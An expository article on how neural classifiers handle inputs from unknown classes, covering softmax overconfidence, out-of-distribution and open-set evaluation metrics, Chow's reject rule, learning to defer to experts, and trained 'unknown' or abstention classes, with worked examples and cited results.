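# Learned unknown classes and reject options in neural networks

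## Why a classifier needs an answer for inputs it does not know

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of categories. It normally picks one of these categories even when the input belongs to none of them. Researchers have tried for decades to let classifiers answer "unknown" as well. A rule that lets a model decline to choose a category is called a reject option. The simplest is to decline whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Other designs add an extra category for everything else, or train the network on examples from outside the list so that it learns to be unsure about such inputs.

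*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is shown a photograph of an aeroplane. The network's last step, called softmax, turns its two outputs into percentages that add up to 100. The full 100% must therefore be split between "cat" and "dog", and the split may well be 95 to 5.

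A system that recognises certain skin lesions may receive a picture of a different skin condition, or of healthy skin (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Most classifiers rely on what this survey calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the inputs in training. According to *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020), the field has known for several decades that networks give meaningless predictions on unknown inputs.

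### From features to probabilities

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, lay out the usual sequence of steps. The main body of the network converts the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, its features. A final layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. Softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the K classes into probabilities:

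$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If the logit for "cat" is 4 and the logit for "dog" is 1, softmax gives about 95% cat and 5% dog. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same percentages, because only the difference between the logits matters. A photograph that matches "cat" poorly can therefore still get a high probability for "cat" if it matches "dog" even more poorly.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability is 95%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Every training example is a cat or a dog, so the penalty has no term for aeroplanes, and the network's output on them depends on whatever features happened to help with cats and dogs. If pointed shapes near the top of the picture helped to separate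 the two animals, a tail fin may push the "cat" logit up. The aeroplane looks nothing like a cat overall, but training did not require the network to learn the features that would show this.

An ordinary classifier can give one of its known labels to a photograph of anything. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes such a classifier as assigning its known labels to an unlimited region of the space of possible inputs. Theorists call the resulting danger open space risk.

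An even split would not quite solve the problem either, because giving 50% to each animal indicates doubt about which of the two is in the image. That might be the right output for a blurred photograph of a small terrier. Li and colleagues distinguish this doubt about the label from doubt about whether any label applies, but softmax can only represent both in the same way.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

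*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides the inputs a classifier may meet into three groups. The known classes are the K categories that the network must tell apart. Everything else is unknown, and no training set can cover it all because the list of possible categories is endless, but a designer can collect some examples and label them "unknown" during training. These examples are the training outliers, also called negatives, background data or known unknowns. The unseen unknowns are inputs of kinds that neither the known classes nor the training outliers included. Much of the confusion about learned "unknown" categories comes from treating the last two groups as one. In one of the paper's experiments, the known classes are the ten handwritten digits, the training outliers are handwritten Latin letters, and the unseen unknowns are characters of the Devanagari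 script, which is used to write Hindi.

Training outliers can easily include, by accident, the kinds of input that are meant to be unknown at test time. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, acknowledges that in the benchmark's first version the categories of the training outliers overlapped with those of the test. This overlap turned the detection of unknowns into ordinary supervised classification. A high score on such a test shows that the network can recognise more examples of what it has already seen, but not that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of input.

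Two research communities work on this problem under different names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical experiment in open-set recognition, where researchers train a model on K of a dataset's N classes and test it on all N. The model must correctly label inputs from the K classes and reject the rest. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the unknown inputs usually come from a different dataset. Yang and colleagues regard the two as essentially the same problem in classification.

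Inputs can also differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, a new class appears, such as the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, a known class appears in a changed form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Formal definitions of semantic shift differ slightly. In Yang and colleagues' definition, it changes the distribution of labels and, with it, the distribution of inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and holds the distribution of inputs fixed under semantic shift. Yang and colleagues' definition fits the aeroplane better, because a new kind of object nearly always changes the distribution of pixels too.

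The distinction matters because it changes the right response. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues put it, and a good classifier should label it as one. *COOkeD* (2025) accordingly counts inputs with only a covariate shift as known, so rejecting them is an error. That convention suits software that sorts photos, but the designer of a self-driving car might prefer the system to hand control to the driver when snow hides a familiar street, even though every object in the scene belongs to a known class.

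The boundary between the two shifts also depends on the list of labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) assumes that an image's label depends only on its semantic part, and measures the degree of both shifts. Yet it notes that beaches and snow, which are background in some datasets, are categories in the large image collection ImageNet-21K.

Researchers call an unknown input near if it resembles the known classes and far if it does not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near datasets as those with only a semantic shift, and far datasets as those with an obvious change of style as well. For a network that knows the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, pictures of bottles and apples are near, while handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far. This sorting by content does not work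 for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors. The finding that far inputs are easier to reject is therefore partly true by definition on the ImageNet benchmarks.

### Measuring how well a model rejects

Most methods in this field end by scoring each input, where a high score means "probably known", and accepting those that score above a threshold. For the cat-and-dog network, the score could be the larger of its two softmax probabilities, which is never below 0.5. The invented results below are for 20 photographs of cats and dogs and 20 of other things.

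| Score | Cats and dogs, right label | Cats and dogs, wrong label | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 20 known and 20 unknown photographs in the table form 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The unknown photograph at 0.97 scores below 2 of the known ones, the one at 0.80 scores below 17, and each of the 18 at 0.60 scores below 19. So 361 of the 400 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.90.

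FPR95 instead uses a fixed threshold. It is the share of unknown inputs that the model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. In this example, accepting 19 of the 20 cats and dogs puts the threshold at 0.70. The model then accepts two of the 20 other photographs, so FPR95 is 10%. Real figures are often far worse. In tests by Li and colleagues on 14 networks with ImageNet as the known data, scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 above 60%.

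FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that authors disagree about whether known or unknown inputs are the "positive" ones. OpenOOD v1.5 treats unknowns as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the model wrongly flags as unknown when it catches 95% of the unknowns.

Neither measure accounts for whether an accepted cat was labelled a dog. Dhamija and colleagues therefore introduced the open-set classification rate. To compute it, one chooses what share of unknown inputs the system may accept and sets the threshold to match. The rate is the share of all known inputs that both clear that threshold and get the right label. If the cat-and-dog network may accept one unknown photograph in 20, the threshold can be 0.90, and the network accepts and correctly labels 16 of the 20 cats and dogs, or 80%. If it may accept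 none, the threshold has to be above 0.97, and the rate falls to 2 of 20, or 10%.

So a network with a respectable AUROC can be close to useless when mistakes are serious. If the single photograph of an unknown that scored 0.97 had scored 0.80 instead, the AUROC would rise only from 0.90 to 0.94, but the rate of correct answers with no accepted unknowns would rise from 10% to 80%. AUROC averages over all pairs of known and unknown inputs, so one unknown in 20 can shift it by at most 0.05, while a strict threshold depends entirely on the few unknown inputs with the highest scores.

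In published results, networks classify far fewer known inputs correctly when they are allowed to accept very few unknown ones. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on digits alone and tested it with Devanagari characters. When it was allowed to accept 10% of the characters, it classified 90% of the digits correctly. At 1% that fell to 8%, and at 0.1% to zero. Bisgin and colleagues trained networks to tell apart the dog breeds in ImageNet and tested them on unknowns such as vehicles and food. Two of their systems had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.968 and 0.966, but when they accepted one unknown in a thousand, the first labelled 2% of the dogs correctly and the second 17%. Without any rejection, both would have labelled about two thirds correctly.

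The threshold must be stricter when unknown inputs arrive more often. If a camera records 10,000 irrelevant objects a day and its classifier accepts 10% of them, the classifier produces 1,000 false labels a day.

A threshold that works for one kind of unknown may also fail for another. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set one threshold so that it accepted 95% of the known images. At that threshold, the network also accepted 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), 11% from LSUN (scenes), and 51% from a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, similar to the one in the invented table. House numbers are usually classed as far from CIFAR-10, so they should have been easy to reject.

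### The catch-all hypothesis

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. Bayesian statisticians give each hypothesis a prior probability, multiply it by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If all the hypotheses on the list are false, the least bad of them can still get nearly all the probability, as "cat" does with the aeroplane. Some prior probability, say 5%, can be reserved for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the models I have considered is right". But the calculation then needs the probability of the data given "something else", and the data cannot confirm "something else" because it makes no definite prediction. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an old exchange about this. The statistician George Barnard objected that computing probabilities for data "requires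 very well defined hypotheses". Dennis Lindley called this a red herring, because a posterior probability is conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and a better one can be added when someone thinks of it. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) keep a catch-all on the list but represent it with a set of probability assignments, and separate each new theory from it when someone proposes one. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that their scheme loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian will converge on the true hypothesis, and offered a repair that keeps a version of that guarantee.

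A learned unknown class uses examples to supply the prediction that a catch-all "something else" lacks. The designer gives the network an extra output, number K+1, and trains it to score highest on the training outliers. "Something else" then has its own logit for every input, so its probability depends on the input like that of any other class. In the digit experiment, "unknown" means roughly "whatever has the features that set letters apart from digits".

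Whether that is good enough depends on an assumption that Dhamija and colleagues state formally, that a network that gives the unknown class a probability near 1 on the training outliers will also rate it above every known class on every unseen unknown. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees this. Li and colleagues think it holds only when the training outliers share some common structure and represent what the system will later encounter. They doubt this can be arranged for driving, where the unknown is different each time. For all methods that learn from outliers, the question is whether a category learned from some unknowns works for others.

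## Rejecting an input when confidence is low

The oldest reject option is to reject an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. This method needs no examples of unknown things, and a short calculation gives the right threshold. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the idea goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who analysed it further in 1970.

### Chow's rule

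Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c, and a correct label costs nothing. Let p be the highest class probability for some input. A classifier that accepts the input and gives it the most probable label will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting costs c whatever the input is. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

$$1 - p > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - c.$$

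If c is 0.2, a wrong label is five times as bad as a rejection and the threshold is 0.8. A photograph that is 70% likely to show a dog has an expected loss of 0.3 if accepted, so the classifier should reject it. At 90%, the expected loss is 0.1 and the classifier should accept it. The exact probability doesn't matter once it is clearly on one side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with the same value of c, where the decision is the same whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. With two classes, there is no reason to reject if c is 0.5 or more, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

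The rule gives the lowest possible expected cost if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If a network overestimates the probability of "dog", for example, a higher threshold for that class can compensate.

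Separate thresholds do not help much with the aeroplane. Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives an aeroplane photograph a logit of 6.0 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". Softmax turns these into 97% and 3%. The expected cost of accepting appears to be 0.03, far below 0.2, so the network labels the aeroplane a dog. Li and colleagues observed a similar error when they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

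The calculation went wrong because the 97% is a conditional probability. It is the probability of "dog" given that the photograph shows either a cat or a dog. The probability that Chow's rule needs is

$$P(\text{dog} \mid x) = P(\text{dog} \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x),$$

where "known" means that the input x belongs to one of the known classes. If the chance that this photograph shows a cat or a dog is 1%, the probability of "dog" is about 1% as well, and the expected cost of accepting it is 0.99. With c at 0.2, a conditional probability of 97% justifies accepting only if the chance that the input is known is at least 82%. Softmax provides no estimate of that chance, and using its output in Chow's rule amounts to setting it to 100%.

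Under the closed-world assumption, every input belongs to one of the known classes. If those classes are cat and dog, their probabilities should sum to 100%, because the only doubt is which of the two the input is. *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, also makes this assumption.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection, the kind Chow's rule deals with, covers inputs on which the model cannot recover the right label, either because the classes overlap there or because the model is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More training data may not help in either case. Novelty rejection covers inputs that are too unlike the training examples, perhaps because a sensor broke or conditions changed.

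### The highest softmax probability as a score

Confidence might still be lower on unknown inputs in practice, even though nothing guarantees it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this by using the highest softmax probability as a score and measuring how well it separated known from unknown inputs. This score is now usually called the maximum softmax probability. Salehi and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Some of the paper's results follow.

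| Training data | Unknown inputs | Average confidence on unknowns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Random (Gaussian) noise | 91% | 0.90 |
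| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit network was on average 91% confident about pure noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because it was usually even more confident about real digits. Its confidence was therefore misleading as a probability but useful for ranking inputs. A noise image with average confidence would pass the threshold of 0.8 from Chow's rule, so a designer who wants to catch noise has to set the threshold from the scores of known inputs instead, as FPR95 does. Even then, the ranking mixes noise with misclassified digits, which had a lower average confidence of 86%.

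Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities to the exponential function in softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a difference of 3.5 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 97%, and a difference of 7 gives it 99.9%.

The weak result in the last row is less damaging than it looks, because accepting the blog text may well have been right. The network's task was to label each word's part of speech, and blogs use the same parts of speech as newspapers, differing mostly in style.

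### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network, built from ReLU units, becomes more confident as inputs become less like anything in its training data. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

For inputs that switch on the same set of units, the whole network reduces to a simple formula in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights. Now take any input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since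 there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ holds the weights for that class in the final region and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α. If the logit for "dog" rises by 0.5 for each unit of α and the logit for "cat" by 0.3, with equal constants, then the network is 88% confident at α = 10 and 99.995% confident at α = 50. The confidence approaches 100% as α grows.

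The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, since otherwise neither class's score would outgrow the other's. Hein and colleagues regard this as a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Two classes can also tie in exceptional directions, but these make up a vanishing share of all directions. A more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes input values can grow without limit. Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

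Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident about each image. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers. They then forced the scaled values back into the valid range for pixels. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

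A threshold on confidence cannot catch such inputs. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before softmax, but the effect still occurs at a larger α. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Each logit in these networks is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities approach an even split far from all of them.

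However, ordinary photographs of unknown classes are not infinitely far from the training data. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the same paper averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on scenes. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for ReLU networks, but confidence can still be informative about many of the inputs a system will receive.

### Learning when to reject

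Another approach is to train the rejection rule itself. In 2016, Cortes and colleagues proposed learning two functions together, a predictor that chooses a label and a rejector that decides whether to use it. Training aims to minimise the same loss as Chow's rule, which is 1 for an accepted input with a wrong label and c for a rejection. If the designer knew all the true probabilities, the best pair would reproduce Chow's rule, but real predictors are more limited. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor can only place a single cut on a line and label the two sides differently, and its confidence is the distance from the cut. The inputs it should reject all lie beyond a certain point on one side. A separate rejector can learn this region, but a confidence threshold rejects a band around the cut.

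*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) builds the reject option into a neural network. An extra output, the selection head, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each input, and the network answers only if the number is high enough. The designer chooses the coverage, the share of inputs the network should answer. Training reduces the error rate on the accepted examples and penalizes the network for accepting too few. A third output learns to label all the training examples, since otherwise the network would concentrate on a subset before it had learned good features.

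On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had an error rate of 6.8% when it had to classify every image. When it could reject 20% of the images, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for a plain threshold on the highest softmax probability. With 30% rejected, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. Their method did better than the plain threshold, but the threshold alone removed most of the errors.

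In many applications a rejected input goes to a person, who also makes mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost c with the expert's chance of being wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best label. They add a deferral output, written ⊥, to the K ordinary ones. For an input x with correct label y and expert's label m, the loss is

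$$L = -\log \frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g_j(x)}} \; - \; \mathbb{1}[m = y] \, \log \frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g_j(x)}},$$

where the g are logits and the sums run over all K + 1 outputs. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which pushes up the correct label. The second term counts only if the expert was right, in which case it pushes up the deferral output.

These two pressures balance so that the network defers when the expert is more likely to be right. Suppose a blurred photograph is 60% likely to show a cat and 40% likely to show a dog, and the expert is right about such photographs 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.9, which gives 32% for "cat", 21% for "dog" and 47% for deferral, so the network defers. If the photograph is instead 97% likely to show a cat, "cat" gets 51% and deferral still gets 47%, so the network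 answers by itself.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with an expert simulated from real people's labels, who was right about 95.2% of the time. In the best version, the network classified 52% of the images itself with 99.2% accuracy, and the combined system reached 96.3%. A method that estimated confidence separately for the network and the expert, then compared the two, reached 95.1%.

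Researchers have since extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both joint training and the case where the classifier already exists. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the basic version is a learned router that chooses among fixed experts, each with a consultation fee, based on expected total cost.

The deferral output and an unknown class are both output number K + 1, but an unknown class is trained on outliers, while the deferral output in these experiments is trained on examples of known classes, such as cats and dogs, that the expert labelled correctly. Cortes and colleagues remark that no example is inherently labelled "reject", because whether to reject it depends on how well the predictor performs on it.

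A learned rejector is limited in how well it can handle novelty, because all these methods minimise an average cost over inputs from the training distribution. If that distribution contains no aeroplanes, changing the decision on every aeroplane doesn't change the average. The proofs that these losses lead to optimal decisions concern the same average. The network may reject an aeroplane because its features resemble those of a difficult cat, or accept it because they resemble those of an easy dog. A robot or other agent that asks for help on this basis has learned which familiar situations are hard, so it may not ask for help in an unfamiliar one.

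Hendrickx and colleagues describe a different design in which the rejector is a separate filter that compares each input with the training set before it reaches the predictor. Such filters are mostly used for novelty rejection, and they often miss the predictor's ordinary mistakes because they don't have access to its output.

### Ambiguous photographs and unknown ones

If confidence mainly measures ambiguity, it should be a poor way to tell ambiguous known inputs from unknown ones. Li and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ImageNet, which gives each photograph one official label even though many show several things. A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mug could reasonably be labeled "desk", "keyboard" or "mug". They used earlier human annotations to find the photographs with more than one valid label, then compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside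 ImageNet's usual thousand. They tested five networks, including a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data.

The networks were much less certain about the photographs with several labels than about other known ones. When these photographs were the known inputs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The comparison is deliberately hard, and the score for ImageNet as a whole was better. But it isolates the error well, because there is little reason to reject a photograph like the desk, which clearly belongs to the known classes and for which any of the valid labels would do.

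The networks also made the reverse error. They were as confident on pictures of striped patterns as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every score based on the logits performed at about chance level. Such errors contribute to the average FPR95 above 60% that Li and colleagues found in tests on 14 networks. For the highest softmax probability alone, the average was 66.5%.

Confidence scores nevertheless perform well compared with other methods. In 2021, Salehi and colleagues called the highest softmax probability a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". Li and colleagues, who consider the whole approach misconceived, agree that such simple scores tend to match the best results even on more sophisticated benchmarks. The scores also require no outlier data and no retraining. This is a good reason to try them first, but a score that matches the best available method can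 still accept most of the unknown inputs.

Better networks also help. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the highest softmax probability was 83% for a small network (ResNet-18) and 56% for the largest one tested. With the largest logit as the score, the figures were 85% and 45%. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the more accurate ones generally separated known from unknown inputs better. Above an accuracy of about 75%, however, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs, so they had already been trained on the "unknown" categories. Their AUROC jumped with almost no change in accuracy.

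## Adding an extra class for everything else

Softmax divides 100% of the probability among its outputs, even when the input belongs to none of the known classes. One remedy is to add an output for "none of these", whose logit can be fixed or learned from examples of unknown things.

### From a fixed logit to a learned class

Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, used the fixed version. As Dhamija and colleagues describe it, they added a constant α to softmax as if it were the logit of one more class:

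$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{\alpha} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The leftover probability stands for "none of the above". With α = 0, logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give 93.6% cat, 4.7% dog and 1.7% neither. Logits of −6 and −9 give 99.7% neither, although ordinary softmax produces the same probabilities for them as for 4 and 1. The size of the logits therefore matters as well as the difference between them. Training also changes slightly, because the loss on a photograph of a cat stays high until the "cat" logit is well above α.

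The constant does not help with an unknown input that gets a large logit. The aeroplane in the earlier example had logits of 6.0 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". With α = 0, the network still assigns it a 97% probability of "dog" and only 0.2% of "neither".

A trainable unknown class replaces α with a logit that depends on the input. If h(x) is the list of features that the network computes for input x, the new logit is

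$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1} \cdot h(x) + b_{K+1},$$

with weights and a constant of its own, like the logit of any known class. Setting the weights to zero and fixing the constant at α gives back the 1990 version. If the network learns to give the aeroplane an "unknown" logit of 9, the probabilities become 95% unknown and 5% dog.

To train this output, the designer labels every training outlier K+1 and uses ordinary cross-entropy:

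$$L = \text{average over known examples of } (-\log p_y) \; + \; \text{average over outliers of } (-\log p_{K+1}),$$

where y is the correct known class. Suppose the network gives a training outlier 70% dog, 10% cat and 20% unknown. The gradient then pushes the unknown logit up with a strength of 0.8 and pushes "dog" and "cat" down with strengths of 0.7 and 0.1. The known class that fits the outlier best gets the largest correction. On a photograph of a cat, the same rule pushes the unknown logit down.

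The extra class also supplies the factor missing from Chow's rule, because 1 − p(K+1) estimates the probability that the input belongs to a known class. This estimate depends on the type and number of outliers in the training data.

### Class weights and the choice of score

Training outliers often far outnumber the examples of any one known class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 100,000 outliers outnumber each class 20 to 1. If some combination of features is equally typical of cats and outliers, a network that minimises the total loss will give "unknown" 20 times the probability of "cat" on inputs with those features. Multiplying the loss on each outlier by 1/20 cancels this bias. Alternatively, the designer can leave training unchanged and subtract 3 from the unknown logit afterwards, which has roughly the same effect because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

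Whether the weights matter depends on how the designer uses the outputs. One option is to reject an input when p(K+1) exceeds a threshold. In an ideal network, the weights multiply the odds of "unknown" by the same factor for every input, so they do not change the ranking of inputs, and a different threshold can undo their effect. Another option is to reject an input when the highest probability of a known class is too low. Here the weights can change the ranking, because that probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the known classes. The simplest option is to take the highest of the K + 1 outputs. This needs no threshold, as Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) note in *LORD*, but the weights then directly affect which inputs are rejected, with no threshold to offset them.

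The first two scores can lead to different decisions on ambiguous inputs. If a blurred photograph gets 48% cat, 47% dog and 5% unknown, the unknown probability is too low to justify rejecting it, but a rule that requires some known class to reach 50% would reject it. The unknown probability is therefore better for detecting novelty alone, while the highest known probability covers both novelty and ambiguity.

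### One region for all unknown things

The last layer limits where a network can place its unknown class. "Unknown" beats known class k when

$$(w_{K+1} - w_k) \cdot h + (b_{K+1} - b_k) > 0.$$

This condition selects everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of features. "Unknown" has to beat all K known classes, so its region is where K such half-spaces overlap. That overlap is always convex, which means that if two points belong to it, so does every point on the straight line between them. The region where p(K+1) exceeds a threshold δ is convex too, because the condition is equivalent to

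$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k - z_{K+1}} < \frac{1 - \delta}{\delta},$$

and the sum on the left is a convex function of the features.

The regions of the known classes are also convex, but cats have a lot in common with one another, while aeroplanes, forests and house numbers may share nothing except that they are neither cats nor dogs. Suppose a network had a single feature, with cats at −1, dogs at 1, and outliers at −5 and 5. A convex region that contained both groups of outliers would also contain the cats and dogs. The earlier layers therefore have to move all the outliers to the same side before the last layer can separate them from the known classes.

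Because a deep network's earlier layers are nonlinear, the inputs it classifies as unknown can form a region of almost any shape in pixel space. But the network is trained only on the outliers in its training set. It will classify other unknown inputs correctly only if the features it learned for those outliers happen to place them in the unknown class too.

Dhamija and colleagues objected to the unknown class on these grounds in 2018, arguing that it forces all unknown inputs into one region, even those that naturally share features with a known class. They illustrated this with their digit experiment, using a network with only two features so that they could plot every input as a point. Most of the Devanagari characters fell in the region of the unknown class, but many others overlapped with the digits, and some of these got high probabilities for a digit.

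Their alternative had no extra class. Instead, it trained the network to give all known classes equal probability when the input was an outlier. The table shows the share of known inputs that each network classified correctly when it was allowed to accept 1% of the unknown ones. In the last two rows, the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, and the training outliers come from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100.

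| Unseen unknowns | Number of features | No outliers | Unknown class | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 2 | 8% | 75% | 96% |
| House numbers | 1,024 | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| The other half of CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 23% | 34% | 35% |

With two features, the unknown class did much worse than the alternative, but with 1,024 it did about as well or better. At the strictest setting, where one house number in 10,000 was accepted, it reached 20%, compared with 11% for the alternative. This suggests that the convex region is a severe constraint mainly when there are few features. With two, the unknown class has to fit into a gap between the ten digits, but with 1,024 there are many directions that no known class uses. A variant of the alternative that also penalised large feature values on outliers did better than the unknown class on both CIFAR tests, at 55% and 43%.

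A network can also have several unknown classes. In *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, Song, Zhang and Lin (2022) trained a set of them on the backgrounds of the network's own training photographs. Each background was assigned to the unknown class it already resembled most, so the rejected inputs could occupy several separate regions. Koch and colleagues treated every outlier as its own class. They found that a single unknown class can be worse than the alternatives, but they did not try one class per outlier in neural networks, where it would require too many outputs.

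### An abstention class trained on Tiny Images

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) answered the objection with experiments in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They acknowledged that an extra class might in theory capture only inputs aligned with its weights, but found that it worked very well in practice. They added an "abstention class" to standard networks and trained it on 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small images. They used cross-entropy without class weights, and used the abstention class's probability as the score.

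The results were compared with published figures for outlier exposure, which trains a network to give near-uniform probabilities on outliers. As in OpenOOD v1.5, FPR95 here is the share of known images that a network wrongly rejects when it correctly rejects 95% of the unknown ones.

| Unknown inputs | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, abstention class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, abstention class |
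|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 17.3% | 0.22% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Random noise | 0.7% | 0.13% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The gains on scenes are large, but on house numbers with CIFAR-100, the abstention class still rejected about 40% of the known images, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between training runs. Its AUROC was 0.85, slightly below the 0.87 for outlier exposure. With another type of network, it again rejected about 40% of the known images, compared with 55% for a threshold on the highest softmax probability, which used no outliers. An abstention class can therefore help with every kind of unknown in a test, but much less with some than with others.

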